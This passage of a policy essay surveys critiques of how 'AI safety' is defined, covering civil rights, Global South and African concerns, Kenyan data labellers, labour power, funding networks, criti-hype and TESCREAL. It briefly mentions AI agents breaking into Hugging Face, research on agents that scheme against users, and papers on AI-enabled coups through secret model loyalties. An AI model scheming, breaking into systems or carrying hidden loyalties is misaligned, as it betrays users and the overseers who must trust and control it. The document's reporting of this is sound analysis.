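On the 16th, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They cited "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and did not mention discrimination. Yet Common Cause signed both this letter and the one about housing, and Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action had signed the civil rights letter in July. These organisations evidently see no conflict between the two causes, but they focused on catastrophe when they wrote about "AI safety".

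### Africa and the India summit

People in much of the world also complain that they had little part in deciding what safety means. When Segun and colleagues published their African agenda in August 2025, no African country had an AI safety institute, and Kenya was the only African member of the international network of such institutes. They cite a survey that found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. The survey's data end in November 2023, so it misses the African Union's AI strategy and South Africa's draft policy, both from 2024.

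The risks these critics describe are often familiar, but they arise in places with fewer defences. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for money by phone. Ugandan police credited facial recognition with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, which alarmed activists who don't trust the government to respect human rights. The risks also include the loss of call-centre jobs to chatbots and the electronic waste that ends up at a dump in Accra.

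Such a wide definition lets in some things that have little to do with AI, such as conspiracy theories about Ebola and the Nigerian government's demand for access to Twitter's systems. The group's five proposals are more selective:

- Governments should base AI policy on human rights, starting with the people most exposed to harm.
- Africa should have its own AI safety institute.
- Schools and public campaigns should teach people about AI and its risks.
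- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
- The African Union should hold a forum on AI safety and security every year.

Segun and colleagues call the dangers of frontier AI universal, although unequal in their effects. They want the African institute to have enough computing power to test frontier models itself, but Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. So they object both to how narrow the safety agenda is and to being excluded from it.

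The New Delhi summit in February 2026 looked like a chance to change this. It was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Eighty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed the final text, three times as many as at Bletchley. Yet the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) doesn't mention human rights or discrimination, although the Bletchley Declaration mentioned human rights, fairness and bias. It also doesn't contain the word "safety". It uses the phrase "secure and trusted AI", and its initiatives are voluntary.

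A wider range of governments therefore agreed on a text with less about the harms critics wanted to add. One reason may be that a government from the Global South doesn't necessarily speak for the people there whom AI harms. Many governments mainly want cheaper access to the technology, and some of them buy surveillance systems. DFRLab noted in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) that civil society and workers' organisations were poorly represented. The Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales asked in *AI Impact Summit* (2026) what the organisers meant by their slogan, "Welfare for all, happiness of all".

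Research ICT Africa, in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), found the summit's commitments thin and complained that global safety discussions still leave out AI-enabled hatred and discrimination in its region. But people who worry about catastrophe were sidelined too. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes how both ethics and safety researchers have moved to side events as the official programme has turned towards innovation.

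At one of those smaller events, research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans to develop tests in more languages, a classification of harms to women, and guidance for governments that buy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) gives an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency, and a test in English would not reveal the problem.

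Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and the language project Masakhane is working on about 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft told the meeting that careful, community-led testing is hard to extend to so many languages and cultures. This is a real constraint, but a company could start with the languages people already use to ask its chatbot for medical advice.

### Shared danger and separate laws

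Defenders of a narrow definition can reply to Silva and Oduro that a catastrophe would kill marginalised people too. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". In a disaster short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, people without good hospitals would probably suffer most. This is a strong reply to the suggestion that preventing catastrophe mainly serves prosperous white men.

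Tegmark's version, however, would equally be a reason for hospitals to stop treating broken legs, since extinction would put an end to those too. A danger can also threaten everyone without everyone having a say in how to prevent it. For instance, a worldwide limit on frontier AI might suit a country that already has leading AI companies better than one that has none. Silva and Oduro would add that Black people have already lived through catastrophes in slavery and colonialism.

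Another common reply is that safety policy can leave discrimination to other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States. Civil rights organisations answer that the government is weakening those laws. The July letter from the Leadership Conference defends disparate impact, the rule that lets people sue over a practice that harms a protected group more than others without good reason, even if nobody meant it to. The Trump administration is trying to abolish this form of liability.

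Without disparate impact liability, a rejected tenant would have to prove that somebody intended the program to discriminate, which the signatories consider nearly impossible. Developers would also have a reason not to look for bias, because a company that never tested its program could more easily say it hadn't known. Calling discrimination a safety problem wouldn't restore the tenant's right to sue. Congress would have to do that by writing disparate impact into law for AI, as the signatories asked.

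## The objection that workers are left out

Union officials and labour researchers say that the usual idea of AI safety leaves out workers. Some workers are hurt while making models safer. Others work under software that monitors them and sets their pace, or bargain with an employer who says AI could replace them. Governments worry about job losses, but they generally treat them as a matter for economists. These three complaints call for different remedies, and only the one about injured workers readily fits the engineering definition of safety.

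### The people who label the abuse

Toxicity filters learn from abusive text that people have to read and label. When OpenAI built such a filter for ChatGPT, it sent the labelling to Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Perrigo (2023) revealed how little they earned in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, and Computer Weekly gives their pay as $1.32 to $2 an hour. According to TIME, the material they labelled included violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. One worker told TIME that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality in front of a child. "That was torture," he said. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early. Some workers lost their jobs and others moved to lower-paid projects.

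The ISO and IEC definition of harm covers injury to people's health and makes no exception for the people who build the product. Anyone who judges ChatGPT's safety only by how often it produces abusive text leaves out that harm and will count this episode as an improvement. Comparisons of energy sources usually count deaths among miners as well as harm to people who breathe the smoke. An AI developer could similarly publish how many people labelled disturbing material for a model, for how many hours, and how many later needed treatment.

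Most of the lawsuits come from people who did related work for Sama, removing violent and sexual posts from Facebook. Nothias (2026) describes three cases against Meta in Kenya. In one, Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In another, Meta argued that moderators couldn't sue it in Kenya because the company wasn't based there. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that they could sue. allAfrica (2026) reported in April that the employment court had found for 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama.

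That ruling hasn't ended the dispute. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports on a claim that works out at 120 million Kenyan shillings per moderator. In November, a human rights group called The Oversight Lab was still demanding compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026), the group's complaint is that workers have to pursue a contractor while Meta can say it never employed them.

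Workers have also begun to organise. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked for contractors of Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI voted in Nairobi to form a union. Kenya now has a Data Labelers Association, which *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes as fighting persistently low pay in AI training. Sama has changed some of its practices, and Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that scores employers, lists the changes in its assessment.

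Poor conditions can also make the filter worse. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, inadequate training, low wages and a lack of mental health protections among their problems. Hurried labellers make mistakes, as do labellers who don't know a dialect, so even a safety team that cares only about the model's behaviour has a reason to ask about working conditions. Developers can now have models do more of the labelling, which spares people some of the worst material, but somebody still has to check a sample.

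### Surveillance and bargaining power

Chen, who warned civil rights campaigners about the word "safety", also thinks policies for "safe AI" miss the surveillance and the "decline of worker power" that make AI profitable. Sara Steffens, a former national officer of the Communications Workers of America, asked a US House subcommittee for guardrails on AI tools that manage employees (*Testimony of Sara Steffens*).

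Some of this is ordinary workplace safety. If a program sets such a fast pace in a warehouse that workers injure their backs, an inspector from the kind of workplace agency Albergotti described can deal with it. But a program that tells a manager which employees have been talking to a union organiser causes no physical injury. Tests of the model would probably miss the problem too, because the model only summarises messages.

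Bargaining power is even harder to fit into a safety test. Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour. Her employer says that software could do her job for $20, and offers her $24. She accepts and loses $12,000 over a 2,000-hour year. She still has a job, so she won't appear in any count of people replaced by AI. She loses the money even if the software makes too many mistakes to replace her.

The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars who study economic power, says that corporations already use the threat of AI in this way. It adds that some companies that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them or took on gig workers. The complaint is unusual among objections to AI safety policy because the harm depends on what workers believe a model can do, so even a weak model with a good reputation could cause it.

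### The case for putting work first

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the disruption of "human agency and economic dignity in the workforce". They cite a study of online freelancing in which the number of writing and coding jobs on offer fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, compared with more manual work. They name six risks:

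- Companies rush out poorly tested models and leave other people to deal with the consequences.
- Automation moves faster than workers can adapt.
- The gains go mainly to the owners of a few companies.
- Poorer countries come to depend on AI from richer ones.
- Students and researchers learn less because they rely on AI.
- Developers train models on the work of writers and artists without paying them fairly.

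Their remedies include better unemployment insurance, retraining, royalties for creators, compulsory watermarks on AI-generated content and a stronger voice for workers in AI policy. They don't want to slow AI down, because they expect development would move elsewhere.

Hazra and colleagues' best argument connects jobs with loss of control. Governments and employers have had to listen to ordinary people partly because they needed people's work. If AI does most of that work, people lose this influence and may have no way to regain it. The argument draws on a distinction between a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, and one that accumulates through smaller losses. Defenders of the narrow goal ought to take it seriously, since their own case rests on irreversible harms.

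Much of the rest is less convincing as an argument about safety. The paper also raises concerns about college essays, peer review and chatbots' political leanings, which leaves it open to Albergotti's objection to broad mandates. It sets out three opposing views but directly answers only the one that safety should be limited to catastrophe. It does not directly answer the view that markets will adapt and create new jobs, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind one of the paper's supporting studies, about scientists who used AI to discover materials.

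The 2026 evidence on how AI affects young people's jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, without a discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak economy may explain much of the decline.

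These results are consistent with companies keeping their staff but hiring fewer beginners. They don't show mass unemployment. They mostly reflect the effects of weaker models than companies can buy now, so they are poor evidence about what happens next.

### What unions have asked for

At first, unions objected mainly to being shut out. Just before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and America's AFL-CIO, signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity because big technology companies dominated the closed event, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say. They cited being fired by an algorithm as one example of a present danger.

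Three years later, American unions have more access to AI companies but agree less about how to use it. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, describes how the American Federation of Teachers joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in using AI. A coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. The coalition's members have good reason to welcome data centres. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July, while other private non-residential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier.

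Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office workers, argued that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Stephen Lerner made a similar appeal in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a compromise in which construction unions use their position to demand safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. That seems sensible and rather urgent, since these unions will have less bargaining power once the data centres are built.

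Outside construction, the demands focus more on control of the workplace. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to negotiate limits on surveillance, the use of workers' data, job displacement and management by algorithm. Hazra and colleagues cite the Writers Guild of America, which has already bargained over AI in scriptwriting.

### The Sanders and Casar proposal

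Senator Bernie Sanders has campaigned on both job losses and catastrophic risks from AI. He appeared with the heads of several major unions and asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres, partly to make sure AI benefits workers (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

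Sanders's next proposal went much further. His office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (3 September 2026) that he and Representative Greg Casar would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

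The announcement doesn't mention jobs, but the ban might protect many of them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is close to the goal in OpenAI's charter of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But the definition may be too broad. It includes systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level, so a court might decide it covers models already on sale.

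Some writers on the left think Sanders has fallen for the industry's marketing. An article in The Nation said he was responding to stories that exaggerate what AI can do, and that Ocasio-Cortez was right to listen to people AI had already harmed. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Even if he is right, his argument isn't very reassuring after July, when agents broke into Hugging Face.

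Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, answers the sceptics in the same socialist magazine, Jacobin. He accepts that Silicon Valley has oversold its products before, but points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf eventually comes. Many of those giving warnings, he adds, are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about the banking system. Phillips argues that people can think advanced AI is more dangerous than the sceptics allow without expecting human extinction. Jacobin presented his article as being about how labour power and state regulation could form a "pincer movement" against those dangers.

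The disagreement affects what someone like the translator should do. If the software is mostly hype, she should refuse the pay cut. If it can do her job, refusing may get her fired, and she would do better to support limits on AI or demand a share of the money it makes.

### Whether employment law would work better

People who want to keep AI safety narrow can reply that employment law and redistribution are better tools for these problems. They have a strong case on job losses. A person who loses a job needs an income and perhaps retraining, whether the cause was AI, foreign competition or a recession. Safety testers have no special knowledge of how generous unemployment benefits should be. Even Hazra and colleagues begin their recommendations with unemployment insurance and retraining.

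Redistribution does much less to address surveillance and lost bargaining power. The translator can't claim unemployment benefit, because she is still employed, and a tax credit wouldn't stop her manager from reading her messages. Employment law could help her more. The British think tank IPPR wants employers to disclose their use of AI and consult their staff before introducing it. It also proposes new bargaining rights and seats for workers on company boards. With such rights, the translator's union could demand evidence that the software works before she accepted $24.

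But such laws are most useful to workers who already have some power. The Roosevelt Institute cites Brookings Institution research that found AI is advancing fastest where workers have the least power. It also warns that federal efforts to block state AI laws could close one of the few routes to concrete protection. Nolan, a writer quoted in Damage Magazine, fears that AI is shrinking the part of the economy in which unions can help anyone. The right to strike gives workers little leverage over an employer who can carry on without them. Employment law can also work slowly when a company outsources the job. In the Kenyan moderators' case, mediation began in 2023 and the court didn't rule for them until 2026.

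Safety regulators could still help without taking over employment policy. They increasingly see what new models can do before the public does, and they could publish which kinds of paid work a model performs reliably and where it fails. Unions and labour ministries would then get some warning, and the translator could check whether her employer was bluffing.

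## The objection that companies and a small research community set the definition

A safety institute will not publish which kinds of paid work a model can do unless it thinks doing so is part of its job. Many critics say that AI companies and a small, well-funded group of researchers taught governments what that job is. Some also say that warnings of catastrophe advertise the companies' products, help the companies write their own rules, or come from a movement with roots in eugenics. Each charge needs its own evidence, and it is hard to believe both the advertising charge and the eugenics charge about the same people.

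### How a definition spreads

Funders can influence which definition of safety governments adopt without persuading anyone. Suppose 100 equally able graduates want to work on AI policy, half of them worried about discrimination and half about loss of control. Funders offer 20 fellowships for work on loss of control and five for work on discrimination. If governments later hire their advisers from among the fellows, four in five advisers will think of safety as preventing loss of control.

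Those figures are invented, but Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied something similar in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a community's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. They began in 2022 with grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up before his exchange collapsed. They then examined four activities: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and community-building through web forums and careers advice.

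They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Many also accepted longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions today.

In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes how people join the AI safety community. A student might read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, start a campus group, attend a boot camp and look for work through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that favours important, solvable and neglected problems. Ahmed thinks AI safety no longer counts as neglected. The organisation's job board has listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and some told her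 they just liked the community. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used FTX grants to take a term off teaching without looking into the funder's aims.

Much of the funding for AI safety comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has spent more than $205 million on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder. A book chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, finds this kind of philanthropy unusually focused on technical problems instead of social ones. Companies also fund research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million, with projects such as detecting AI agents that scheme against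 their users and identifying dangerous proteins.

Critics of the narrow view now also have large funders. Brad Leclerc's *Closing the Gap* reports that ten foundations promised $500 million in October 2025 for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The money covers five years, so the annual amount is roughly equal to what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety. Leclerc describes the pledge as about four times Open Philanthropy's spending because he compares the five-year total with a single year.

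Some of the money pays for access to government. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that groups linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of a fellow whom Open Philanthropy placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows the funder had access, but not that it had much influence. Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was an obvious choice to lead that work anyway, and only one of the nine forums the senators held was mainly about doomsday scenarios.

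Ahmed also worries about journalism. She told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists pay for fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field. She considers that a distortion. But a fifth is far from a monopoly, and the lists are meant to measure influence, which she agrees people in the safety field have.

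Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that every social movement raises money, recruits talented people and talks to governments. That's true of the unions and civil rights organisations in the previous two sections. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics. Its best evidence is about how quickly a well-funded group can supply trained people when governments suddenly want advice, as they did after ChatGPT.

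Paul Christiano's career shows how few people may be involved in defining safety. He worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began as a project, before taking his posts at the US government's institute and on OpenAI's board. His expertise explains all these roles, but they also mean that a company, its evaluator and its government have all relied on one person's idea of what to look for.

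### Responsibility in company documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic discussed under the heading of safety and how their wording gave some people authority over it. They searched the companies' websites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and analysed 75 documents, mostly blog posts and opinion pieces. Two of the researchers coded samples until they agreed on the categories, and one then coded the whole collection.

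They distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and answer for harm that has already happened. The companies spread responsibility widely, among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but were much vaguer about who would face consequences when a model hurt somebody.

Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules, which it said "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". It wanted changes only after thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", because it feared that burdensome rules would discredit the ones needed to prevent catastrophe.

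Both companies were asking for light regulation, but neither passage was simply an attempt to escape blame. Google defended the courts' existing powers and wrote that leaving some decisions about AI to companies "would be undemocratic". Anthropic argued for binding rules, though only on the risks it considered most serious, so the rules would not help a rejected tenant.

OpenAI wrote that advocating for safety would not be enough to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. It said it also had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". This implies that building more powerful AI is part of making AI safe, a conclusion that serves the interests of a company that builds it.

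The study has some weaknesses. "Responsibility" was one of the search terms, so the documents would be expected to mention it often. "Accountability" was another, which makes their vagueness about it more significant. But contracts and laws normally determine who pays damages, so blog posts are an unlikely place to find that information. The collection also ended in July 2025, and one OpenAI document calls GPT-4 the company's latest model. Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for embedded evaluators and legal limits on the speed of development, which are not narrowly targeted measures.

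### Whether warnings advertise the product

A company that says its product might end the world is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a technology's marketing claims. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh applied the word to coverage of the Bletchley summit, in which even critical journalists repeated the story of an unstoppable technology.

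The linguist Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, raises this objection against the whole field. She had mocked an open letter from investors and AI companies about building AI for "a better future", attributing it to the "AI Safety" crowd, and safety researchers complained that they had nothing to do with it. Bender answered that some people had signed both that letter and the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In her view, those who expect doom and those who expect paradise are talking only to each other, and they leave out the people who build the technology, sell it and suffer from it.

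Bender's best evidence is a report commissioned by the US government. It proposed banning the training of models above a certain amount of computing power, and suggested a limit just above what the leading models of the day had used. Bender pointed out that such limits always seem to fall just beyond what companies have already built, so the products on sale are never the dangerous ones. But a ban on bigger models would have badly hurt companies whose investors were paying for them.

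She also wrote that fear of losing control depended on believing that language models were "about to combust into consciousness", but the fear doesn't require that belief. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later needed persistence, skill and a poorly guarded test, and the break-in can be explained without deciding whether they were conscious.

Former OpenAI employees told Transformer that the company discouraged staff from publishing warnings about AI, which it presumably would not do if warnings were good advertising. One recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and another said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its dangers. Transformer argues that executives do use warnings to sell, by presenting their company as the responsible one that must build the technology first. Both accounts could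 be right, since an executive can talk publicly about danger while the press office blocks research that would embarrass the company.

The concern is also much older than today's AI products. Norbert Wiener issued his warning in 1960. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded his research institute about 25 years ago, and Transformer reports that most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until recently. This history doesn't explain why executives repeat the warnings today, but a warning that helps sell a product may still be true.

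### Whether warnings help companies write the rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Even strict rules can help large companies, which might ask for them because smaller competitors find them harder to afford. If safety tests cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half.

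Marsh suspects something like this, and points out that technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the European Union. One of the main funds for civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year. But the larger figure covers lobbying on every subject, so it is evidence that these companies could capture a regulator, not that they used talk of catastrophe to do it.

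Loi and colleagues add that catastrophe is a comfortable worry for a company, because profits continue if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. This leaves out the possibility that governments believe the warnings and stop the companies, as Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would do.

The companies' requests don't fit the simple version of the charge well. Google and Anthropic asked for lighter rules than a company would want if it hoped to burden its rivals with paperwork, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk. A milder and more plausible version is that companies prefer rules about rare disasters, which they can meet with tests they designed themselves, to rules that would make them pay for ordinary harms. De and colleagues' examples are consistent with this.

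Many safety advocates are not on the companies' side. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely. The campaign group PauseAI condemns violence but wants development halted, and the founder of its American branch spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Ahmed says that people who want everything stopped have received little funding, which suggests that donors preferred research that could continue alongside the companies' work. She also cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who answers that even a call to stop AI spreads hype by exaggerating what it can do, though that argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now.

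### The charge of descent from eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most serious accusation. The acronym stands for seven beliefs or movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them involve improving on humanity with technology, creating superhuman intelligence, or protecting a vast future in space. Torres spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety.

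According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres used three kinds of evidence: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and projects, and histories of eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also quote discriminatory remarks by prominent members of the later movements and point to their preoccupation with IQ.

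Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI inherited eugenic ideals. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, people in that race use the language of safety "to evade accountability". However, Globaia, in a version for general readers, notes that not everyone linked to the TESCREAL movements holds all the beliefs, and that many people who work on AI don't know of the connection.

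Brennan's main reply is that the TESCREAL label treats separate beliefs as one. Many people worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. The label covers both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, but Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan accepts that the two share some unusual assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that people should elect their leaders. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual. Someone who thinks AI may cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, whatever they believe about the distant future.

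An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in AI. Likewise, Huxley's biography has no bearing on whether an AI agent will obey its instructions.

Where an idea came from matters more when it is a value judgement. Someone who ranks people by intelligence may well care less about harm to those they rank low, and that could affect which harms they study. The discriminatory remarks are therefore the most relevant part of Gebru and Torres's evidence. The remarks would be stronger evidence if someone showed that the people who made them also decided what safety institutes test.

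Torres's account also undermines the idea that warnings are advertising. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for AI companies, because the founders of DeepMind and others believed in superintelligence before they had anything to sell. If so, the founders probably meant their warnings, though investors and marketing departments may have found a use for them later.

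### Safety research on concentrated power

Some safety researchers now study the power of AI companies directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four other researchers, argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. Hazra and colleagues warned that people lose influence once nobody needs their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same reasoning to taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and to culture as well as government and business. Competition makes the process hard to stop, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

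*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help, but AI could do their jobs. The paper identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that developers build into systems other people rely on, and exclusive access to the most powerful models. Company executives are among the possible plotters. The proposed remedies include checking models for hidden loyalties and ensuring that more than one institution has access to the best models.

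Both papers came from inside the community that critics describe. Forethought published the second and is also the source of a longtermist paper that Loi and colleagues attack. People who worry about catastrophe can therefore see corporate power as a danger, though they mostly treat it as a future one. Neither paper would help a content moderator in Nairobi who wants to sue Meta today.

### Criticism from inside

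Safety researchers themselves have complained about how closed their field is. Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked colleagues outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Many post on LessWrong, a web forum, instead. They have a decent excuse, because even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed.

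Transformer argues that the result is groupthink. Researchers, funders and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, houses and friends, and many of them can end up working on the same fashionable topic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of work on the inner mechanisms of models misguided and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. A group of researchers compared studies of scheming AI with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into apes' signs because they hoped that apes could talk.

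Independent checks could catch such mistakes, but they seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. A new paper can rarely cite a replication, because nobody has had time to attempt one. A better test would be to count how many results somebody had checked by two years after publication.

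Navaie proposes a code under which journals, funders and laboratories would score safety research on how easily outsiders can check it. This would help show whether a finding about scheming is real. It would do less to address how research subjects are chosen, since a reviewer can confirm every number in a paper without asking why its funder wanted that danger studied rather than another.

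## The objection from the political right, and the change from safety to security

Many American conservatives also think a small group defined AI safety to suit itself, but they want fewer rules, not different ones. They say companies, officials and campaigners have used the word to build political views into chatbots, slow a promising industry and protect the companies already leading it. People who hold this view have run the US government since January 2025, so they have had to decide themselves which AI is acceptable.

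### Vance, "woke AI" and Sacks

US Vice President JD Vance made the case to other governments in February 2025 at the Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, in a passage that the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes with approval. The Washington Times (2025) reported his best-known line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

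In the full speech (Vance, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025), Vance argued that restricting AI just as it was taking off would paralyse it. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He complained that European privacy law was so expensive to follow that some small firms blocked European users. He supported protecting children from online predators, but not stopping adults from reading opinions that officials consider misinformation. He didn't dismiss every safety concern, and he promised to stop hostile governments from stealing or misusing American AI. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech "a much-needed paradigm shift".

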